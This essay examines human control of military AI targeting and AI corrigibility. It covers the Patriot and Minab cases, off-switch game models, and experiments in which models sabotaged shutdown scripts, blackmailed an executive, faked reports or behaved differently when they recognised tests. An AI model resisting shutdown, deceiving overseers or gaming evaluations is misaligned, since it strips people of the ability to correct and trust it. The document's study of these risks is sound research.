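All three problems affected the Patriot, an American air defence system whose software tracks and classifies objects in the sky, then either recommends firing or fires by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the first accident. On 23 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The software of an American Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and therefore as a threat to the battery. The battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its transponder had failed without warning the airmen. The American crew had about a minute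 to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, killing both British airmen.

The Patriot crew had little time, but the inquiry thought that even a brief delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The crew had no wider picture of the air traffic around them because their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

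On 2 April a Patriot unit near Karbala shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had misclassified a jet as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" but gave no order to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers caused it to fire. The officer could have withheld the order, but did not realise that it amounted to a decision to fire.

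The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights in view of the radars, even rare misclassifications were likely to kill someone eventually. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

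### Experiments on automation bias

Accident inquiries cannot show how often people defer to machines, because nobody investigates cases where deferring does no harm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how often people defer in an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and whether the advice was correct.

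Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. But changing an answer was often sensible, because participants got only about 53 per cent right in the practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, and some of the advice was correct. These rates therefore show how much participants relied on AI, but not whether they relied on it too much.

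A second experiment measured how often people followed wrong AI advice. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 participants in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the predicted chance of following wrong advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

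This is encouraging, but as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers from one country, and they took part three years after the public did. They also did much better in practice, getting 77 per cent right against the public's 52 per cent. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but people with higher scores may differ in other ways too.

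Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is probably misleading. The cadets' 516 trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice would have produced, and random assignment would have made the advice correct in roughly half of them. If so, the 229 reported rejections would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes cadets who already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it.

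Neither experiment tested errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. These may matter more in targeting, since a file without warnings can look as if someone has checked it. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the software can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

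### A tempo calculation

If software proposes *n* targets an hour and *r* reviewers do nothing else, each target gets 3,600*r*/*n* seconds of one reviewer's time. Twenty is a realistic number of reviewers. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used 20 people and the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

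US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The 18th Airborne Corps had a more ambitious goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, Emelia Probasco reported in a 2024 study of its work with Maven.

The table assumes that 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, that a full check takes ten minutes, and that reviewers approve whatever they have no time to check. It also assumes that reviewers who check a wrong target still accept it 8.3 per cent of the time, as the cadets did.

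| | 1,000 targets a day | 1,000 targets an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each target | 1,728 seconds (about 29 minutes) | 72 seconds |
| Share of targets that get a full check | 100 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Wrong targets proposed | 50 a day | 50 an hour |
| Wrong targets approved | About 4 a day | About 44 an hour |

When the pace increases 24-fold, wrongful approvals increase more than 250-fold, because reviewers have to stop checking most targets. Missing information matters more at the slower pace. If the file contains no sign of half the errors, wrongful approvals rise from 4 to 27 a day, even though reviewers still have 29 minutes for each target. At the faster pace they rise only from 44 to 47 an hour, because reviewers were already missing nearly all the errors. Stronger automation bias has less effect in this example. Using the public's 18.2 per cent adds about five wrongful approvals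 a day at the slower pace and fewer than one an hour at the faster pace.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates for Iran, where many targets had been on lists for years and reviewers could start before the war. The figures depend mostly on the assumption that reviewers approve what they cannot check. If reviewers rejected those proposals instead, they would make only about one wrongful approval every two hours at the faster pace, but 880 of every 1,000 proposals would be rejected unchecked, which a commander who adopted the software for its speed may not accept.

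People may approve recommendations without much scrutiny for reasons other than haste. Early reports said that Israeli personnel in Gaza had only seconds to review each recommendation from Lavender, a program that identified suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, a reviewer with hours to spend could have followed the rules and approved the same targets, and the problem would lie with whoever set the confidence threshold.

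### Action initiated by AI

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of *Joint Targeting*, its doctrine for selecting targets and matching weapons to them. The Pentagon has not published the text, but Bloomberg saw internal documents. According to Amoussou's summary of Bloomberg's report, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), a human operator currently initiates each action, and the doctrine describes possible systems in which AI could start some steps under human supervision. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), an account of the same reporting by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, describes this as a possible transition to AI initiating action "under human control". A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

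"Control" could mean several things in the phrase "human approval without human control." Suppose software detects a rocket launcher, sends a drone for a closer look, chooses an artillery battery and drafts the order to fire.

- An officer might have to approve the order before anything happens.
- The battery might fire unless an officer objects within, say, 30 seconds. This resembles the arrangement for operator-supervised weapons.
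- An officer might set the area, the period and the permitted types of target that morning, and leave the software to initiate any strike that falls within those limits.
- In the weakest sense, a commander might simply have authority over the unit that runs the software and answer for what it does.

The first two differ most when reviewers are overloaded. The 880 unchecked proposals in the calculation lapse if silence means refusal, but guns fire on the targets in all of them if silence means consent. The number of errors that get through therefore depends on which rule applies, and a doctrinal commitment to human control is incomplete unless it specifies the rule.

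Who initiates a step is less important. Software that sends a drone for a second look gives the reviewer more information and hurts nobody, but an officer can initiate a search for targets and then approve whatever comes back. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting" the chain of steps that leads to a strike and AI "controlling" it. This distinction is a better test than who initiates a step, but the boundary is hard to locate when software has already ranked the options.

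In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano define meaningful human involvement as the sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs, either at the point of decision or through authority over the system's design. Including authority over design makes the definition broad, since an engineer's choices years earlier could count as involvement in a strike that nobody examined on the day. Their practical proposals are stricter, and include decision logs that auditors can inspect and compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold.

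### The school in Minab

A US strike on a school at the start of the war in Iran has become the main test case for these concerns. On 28 February 2026 at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its surroundings in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

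The school's site had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because the relevant systems did not share data.

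US forces used Maven, software made by Palantir, extensively in the campaign. It combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed ways to do it. Maven used Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Neither account shows that Claude suggested the school as a target.

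The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had not yet ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an error. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), and there was no sign of its release in November. Public information about the role of software therefore comes from officials and other sources who spoke to reporters, and their emphasis has shifted.

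In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they regarded as a common kind of human mistake in war. Albergotti (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former military officials and others. The compound was probably a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance and keep on a list, and human reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. Because their information was outdated, they would have had little reason to doubt the target.

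Three sources later told CNN, according to The New Arab, that the targeting platform had contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Some personnel at Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the campaign, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information about the site, but it had not. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "Blames AI" is too strong, since overreliance was one of several contributing causes. Palantir replied that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that look for such inconsistencies.

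The July and September accounts seem to conflict over whether the software gave a warning. Both could be true, because the software could have flagged the file as old without detecting that the building had become a school. If CNN's sources are right, people had a reason to check and did not take the time. If Bloomberg's are right, others took the absence of an alert as reassurance, which would be an error of omission. Either way, the information was already defective when the file reached a reviewer. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm might have checked other sources, but it had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

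No investigation has publicly established that AI selected the school, misidentified it or overruled a person who objected. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that public debate has focused too narrowly on whether an AI system made the mistaken identification. They are right, because software can contribute to a wrongful strike without misidentifying anything if it lets a headquarters process targets faster than its staff can verify them.

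On 16 September, witnesses discussed AI targeting before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, the information or the ability to challenge a recommendation. That ability depends partly on rank and procedure. Even an unbiased sergeant who suspects that a building is a school needs someone to call and the right to delay the strike.

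### Human error without machines

People also shoot the wrong people when no software is involved. Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes such a mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an October 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos made this mistake despite having experienced soldiers, working radios and full authority to refuse.

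Ramos concedes that AI might have changed the outcome by comparing the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer intentions from ambiguous behaviour. His own case shows a person misjudging exactly that kind of scene, so it supports his concession better than his opposition. He bases his opposition on a general argument that AI computes probabilities but does not judge, which does not establish whether people or AI would make fewer mistakes.

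Rejecting a machine's output can be fatal too. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew overrode it under extreme stress. The US Navy's inquiry made the narrower finding that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. On either account, the people on board might have survived if the crew had relied more on the system.

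Direct comparisons of people and targeting software are scarce. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for such a fast-changing field, and recognising an object is only part of deciding whether to attack it.

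These figures do show why independent judgement is valuable. If Maven is wrong 40 per cent of the time and an analyst 16 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same object only 6.4 per cent of the time (0.40 × 0.16). In most other cases of error they will disagree, which gives someone a reason to look again. But an analyst who accepts Maven's answer without checking it will be wrong 40 per cent of the time instead of 16. The benefit also depends on the analyst and Maven using separate sources of information. At Minab, according to the officials, the software and the reviewers relied on the same outdated record.

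## Whether an AI system accepts correction and shutdown

Alignment researchers study cases where a person decides to stop or change an AI system and the system works against that decision. By contrast, people assume that targeting software will drop any target a reviewer refuses, even though the reviewers may be rushed or badly informed.

### Why an objective can favour resistance

An AI agent can resist shutdown even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose developers give an agent the objective of keeping a bridge under observation. If someone switches the agent off, the bridge may go unwatched, so an agent that plans ahead will rate staying on above shutting down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off.

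The same reasoning applies to a change of objective. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value of some function *U*, although its programmers meant to give it a different function, *U\**. The agent uses *U* to evaluate a switch to *U\**, and by that measure the switch is usually a loss. It may understand that the programmers made a mistake and still have no reason to help them correct it. It would even have an incentive to make them believe that it was already pursuing *U\**. An agent that understands a commander's intent will therefore not necessarily act on it.

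Researchers dispute how far this generalises. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems which suggest that agents meeting a few apparently harmless conditions will often interfere with their own shutdown button, either to keep people from pressing it or to get it pressed, even when this means giving up something else they value. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent with any respect for human preferences would not meet this condition once somebody had asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. He adds that an agent may have many goals, and that staying switched on may serve one and conflict with another.

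These are good objections to the claim that every capable agent will resist, but they assume that the agent has a preference for heeding requests that is strong enough to outweigh its task. Someone has to build in that preference and check that the agent has it.

### Four requirements

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They list four minimum requirements:

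1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems. Any agent it creates must also be corrigible.

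The list refers only to programmers. In an army, the operator, the commander and the manufacturer's engineers might all want to correct the same system, perhaps in different ways, and the definition does not rank them.

Obedience is only part of accepting correction and shutdown. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) imagine a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could shut down every time a user asked, yet steer the conversation so that the user never did. They therefore add two conditions to obedience. The human must be vigilant, which means requesting shutdown whenever the available information suggests that carrying on would be worse. The system must also be cautious, so that shutting it down does no net harm. The caution condition rules out systems that obey but have made themselves indispensable. For example, an air defence program that had taken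 over every radar in a sector might obey a stop order instantly, but no commander would dare to give one during an attack.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system that obeys, ensures vigilance and is cautious will on average leave the human no worse off than under a neutral baseline. They point out that meeting these conditions depends on the particular human as well as the system. The same software might meet them with a rested officer but not with an exhausted one.

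**Reliability** is also distinct from corrigibility. A munition that works perfectly on every flight is reliable, but if it has no radio receiver, nobody can correct it after launch. An agent that crashes every week may still be fully corrigible if it lets its engineers rewrite it.

If developers could align a system completely, correction would be largely unnecessary. Corrigibility is for the more likely case in which they have got something wrong, and Nayebi (2026) presents it as a narrower target than specifying all of human value. A system can also serve its user's interests without being corrigible. One of Carey and Everitt's imaginary chatbots manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it has worked out the user's real interests and shuts down whenever those interests require it. If it misjudged them, the user would have no way to correct it.

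### Why rewarding shutdown is not enough

One remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when somebody presses the button, but the reward must equal the value the agent expects from finishing its task. Suppose that value is 10. If shutting down is worth 2, the agent gains by keeping the button unpressed. If it is worth 15, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, and alarming the programmers might be the quickest way. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but it stops matching the task's value as soon as the task starts going better or worse than expected.

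Soares and colleagues examine a formula that keeps adjusting the reward to match what the agent expects to get by carrying on. An agent with this formula won't sacrifice any reward to influence the button, but it also won't sacrifice any to keep the button effective. If it writes control software for heavy machinery, it will leave out the response to the shutdown button if that saves a minute.

The formula can also make the agent overvalue a pointless plan, because it counts only the cases in which the button stays unpressed. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent arranges for tails to trigger the button, only heads remains in the calculation, and the agent values the arrangement at 10.

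In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their conditions. In 2023, Carey and Everitt still found no algorithm that made systems accept correction across plausible toy examples. A more recent approach trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues came close to this in small grid games, where their agents collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. He objects that an agent with no preference about how long it runs will pass up the benefits of running longer, however large they are.

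### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues try to give an AI system its own reason to keep its off switch working. Their robot aims to benefit a human but is unsure what the human wants. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that an action has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20, and the human knows which value is correct.

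- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The robot does best by deferring to the human, even though it is fairly confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring, and has a reason to bypass any human who might make a mistake.

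If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*. With an error rate of 10 per cent, it is worth 6.8. Once *e* exceeds one third, deferring is worth less than the 4 the robot gets by bypassing the human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human's error rate falls as the stakes rise, rather than staying constant. This favours deference in this example. In one version of their formula, the human would wrongly stop 27 per cent of the good actions but let through only 12 per cent of the more serious bad ones, and deferring would still be worth about 5.4.

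### Deciding under fire

Combat pressure makes people err more often, but the two kinds of error affect the robot's choice differently. If *a* is the share of good actions that the human wrongly stops and *b* is the share of bad actions that the human wrongly approves, deferring is worth 8(1 − *a*) − 4*b*. The robot does better by bypassing the human when 2*a* + *b* is greater than 1.

A reviewer who approves everything has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Deferring to that reviewer is worth 4, the same as acting alone, so the robot loses nothing by asking. Automation bias therefore makes human approval worthless without giving the system any incentive to evade it. A reviewer who stops every bad action but also more than half of the good ones does give the system that incentive. An officer who keeps halting attacks because a building might be a school would have this effect, at least if the system classifies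 most of those halts as mistakes.

Waiting also has no penalty in this model, though it usually does in combat. If the delay subtracts 2 points because the target may move, the robot bypasses the human once *e* exceeds one sixth instead of one third. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the main results of the original game depend on human feedback carrying no penalty.

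For weapons, the most serious problem is that the robot relies on its own estimates. Suppose it correctly estimates that the human errs 40 per cent of the time. It calculates a value of 3.2 for deferring and 4 for acting, so it acts. But if such actions are good only half the time, acting loses 5 points on average, while deferring even to this poor judge would lose only 1. When the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in 2003, the crew was hurried and the software had misclassified the aircraft, so giving the software a reason to bypass hurried crews would not have saved the airmen.

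Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend bypassing human control in some cases with the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. Nobody would want the car to give the toddler an off switch. The example is persuasive, but the same calculation about human error applies to a captain who has not slept for two days. She does not lose her authority to stop an attack when her error rate passes one third, and an army could hardly accept a weapon that decided when she had lost it.

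Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and therefore reject an AI system's advice when it would help them most. On this view, decision-makers who recognise this limitation should commit beforehand to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. This conclusion is radical, but it lets humans choose who decides, whereas in the off-switch game the robot makes that choice.

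### Objections to the model

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that even a small chance of human error can give an AI system reason not to defer to a person. In one example, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer reflects what she wants. If there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer will misrepresent what she wants, the assistant does better by not asking. This threshold falls as the assistant becomes more confident that the booking is worth making.

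Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. If Alice's answer has a 2 per cent chance of being misleading, the assistant has no reason to avoid hearing it, but will book the hotel whatever she says. A weapon could likewise receive a stop order, take it into account and continue. In war it would have reason to doubt the order, because enemies jam and imitate radio signals.

An AI system with private information may not accept shutdown even from a human who never makes a mistake. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is the old or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely.

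| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a user with version 1.0 has to refuse, because the possible results of +3 and −5 average to a loss, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average result is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. So even though both sides want the same thing and reason perfectly, the best joint plan has the AI act without asking half the time. The problem disappears if the AI can tell the user everything it knows, but giving the user more information without giving all of it can make the AI defer less often. A weapon whose sensors detect things its operator cannot see is in a similar position.

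Uncertainty about human wishes also doesn't help if the programmers have described those wishes wrongly. Soares and colleagues imagine a system designed to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and study people's reactions to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives formal cases in which similar programming errors remove the system's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

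Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that if the robot can learn about the human's wishes in some other way, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference is "hostage to the information architecture". Deference also has a drawback, since a robot that is more uncertain than necessary leaves its switch enabled but does less useful work.

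The model is best read as an account of incentives rather than a description of existing software. Neth points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. Experiments are needed to find out whether these systems resist shutdown.

### Experiments on shutdown

Thorstad describes the most comprehensive study so far, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research (latest version 2026). They gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

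The researchers had not yet told the models to allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the prompt explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent when the prompt stated that this instruction took priority over all others.

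Other accounts of the study are more alarming. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports sabotage in up to 97 per cent of runs for some models, even under explicit instructions to allow shutdown, and gives a total of over 100,000 trials. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Grok 4 interfered about 90 per cent of the time under the strongest wording. These accounts may describe different prompts or earlier versions of the work. Thorstad's figures are probably the better guide to the effect of clear instructions, because he gives a separate result for each wording. Newer models have since superseded the three most resistant ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems now in use.

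In an experiment by Anthropic, each model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Leading models blackmailed the executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs, according to *The Law of Stop*. In a deliberately extreme version, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

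Resistance can also take the form of evading correction while appearing to accept it. *The Law of Stop* describes a case study by Yida Lu and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents doing financial work faced dismissal for poor results. They faked profit reports, destroyed the evidence, and denied it when someone confronted them. *SurvAIval* (2026), which measures self-preservation in AI agents, sorts such behaviour into four forms:

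- **open**, such as arguing or pleading to keep running
- **delay**, such as stalling or handing a decision back to the human
- **covert**, such as misreporting results or underperforming on purpose
- **intervention**, which means acting on the shutdown mechanism itself

It grades severity separately, by how far the agent goes towards preventing the outcome people want. This distinction is useful to a commander because an agent that objects loudly and then stops is under better control than one that politely delays until stopping no longer matters. The maths experiment counted only cases where the model kept working, so it could not have detected a model that shut down on time after filing a false report.

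### Survival, confusion or play-acting

In July 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models reach their outputs, examined an earlier version of the Palisade experiment. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* attributes the shutdown resistance of the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The resistance vanished when the team stated that complying with shutdown took priority. Thorstad reports that in three leading models it also vanished when the team explained how to comply, or said that a more capable system would replace the model. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more when told it would be replaced.

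Palisade has some evidence on the other side. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, models resisted more when told that they would never run again. The maths problems were the same, so a tendency to finish them does not obviously explain the difference. But the warning may also have made the scenario resemble the many stories in models' training data in which a computer resists being shut down.

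Task completion seems to best explain most of the maths results. That is still a concern, because the original argument for expecting resistance to shutdown never assumed that a system would value its own survival. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems fits the reasoning in the bridge and coffee examples. The experiments have not shown a general tendency to stay switched on whatever the task. This affects the remedy, because clearer orders can resolve a conflict between instructions but may not restrain a system with a lasting objective of its own.

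University of California researchers found that AI models acted to prevent the shutdown of peer models, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. Neither self-preservation nor an unfinished task explains this behavior very well. Fortune (2026) reports several possible explanations, including imitation of human loyalty and a general aversion to harming other agents.

The tests may also produce some of the behaviour. An inbox containing both a shutdown plan and a guilty secret resembles the opening of a thriller, and a model may simply continue the story. Simpler tests avoid the dramatic setup but reveal less about motives. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between the words KEEP and STOP, and cautions that choosing KEEP does not show a motive to survive.

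Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer catastrophe from the Palisade study. Nothing harmful was at stake, it was a single study of a single task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions removed much of it. These are fair points about human extinction, which is his subject, but they are less reassuring for an army. A stop order in battle may be two words over a bad radio link, with no reasons given and no statement that it overrides all other orders. If a system complies only when the order is complete and well explained, its commander has lost some control, even if the system has no wish to survive.

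*The Law of Stop* suggests relying less on the model and putting the power to stop in the surrounding program, since the model's output has no effect until that program executes it. This is sensible and would work against every motive discussed here, as long as the model cannot alter the program. Soares and colleagues would accept it only as a second line of defence. They think it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, because a sufficiently capable one may find a gap they overlooked.

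### Systems that recognise a test

Engineers find malfunctions by reproducing the conditions of use. If a drone's receiver fails in 5 per cent of flights under enemy jamming, it will fail in about 50 of 1,000 test flights under the same jamming, because the receiver works the same way whether or not it is being tested.

An AI system might recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a system would ignore 5 per cent of stop orders in operation, but recognises 98 per cent of tests and always complies in those. The chance that it resists in any one test is then 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent, and the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 tests is 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Testers who saw none, and assumed that the system behaves the same way in operation, would conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it ignores fewer than 0.3 per cent of stop orders, when the true rate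 is 5 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind would help only because the system would fail to recognise a few of them.

A system could accept shutdown in tests and resist it elsewhere without intending to deceive anyone. Training may have led it to associate stopping on request with certain surroundings, such as a tidy set of files and an explicit shutdown button. Retraining the model each time it resists in a test could strengthen that association instead of removing the tendency to resist. The more worrying possibility, which would produce the same test results, is that the system is pretending to accept correction. Soares and colleagues described the incentive for this in 2015, when they argued that an agent could benefit from appearing to share its programmers' goal until they can no longer correct it.

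A model might also behave worse in the blackmail scenario than it would in a real company because it takes the scenario for fiction. An artificial test is therefore weak evidence about real use, whether it finds a high rate of resistance or none.

Developers have begun to treat a model's ability to recognize tests as a risk in itself. Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 safety policy from Meta that lists awareness of evaluations and of monitoring among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control. The natural response is to make tests harder to tell apart from ordinary work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) aims to turn any trajectory, the record of an agent's actions on a task, into a shutdown test, and Sahoo proposes mixing small corrections for military agents into routine commands. Realistic tests are harder to build when the stakes are high. Testers can hide a request to stop sorting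 files among a hundred similar requests, but it is harder to stage a war in which an agent believes that stopping will lose the battle.

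## Loss of control as alignment researchers and AI regulators define it

Shutdown experiments test whether one model obeys one order. Governments and AI companies need a broader term because they have to decide which dangers a developer must assess and which incidents it must report. Many use "loss of control", but define it differently.

### The definitions side by side

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses "loss of control" for cases where nobody controls at least one such system and getting control back would be "extremely costly" or could not be done at all. This includes a disaster that people could reverse at enormous expense. The 2025 edition instead required that there be no clear path to regaining control, which left it uncertain whether such a disaster would count. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI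 Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses the older condition.

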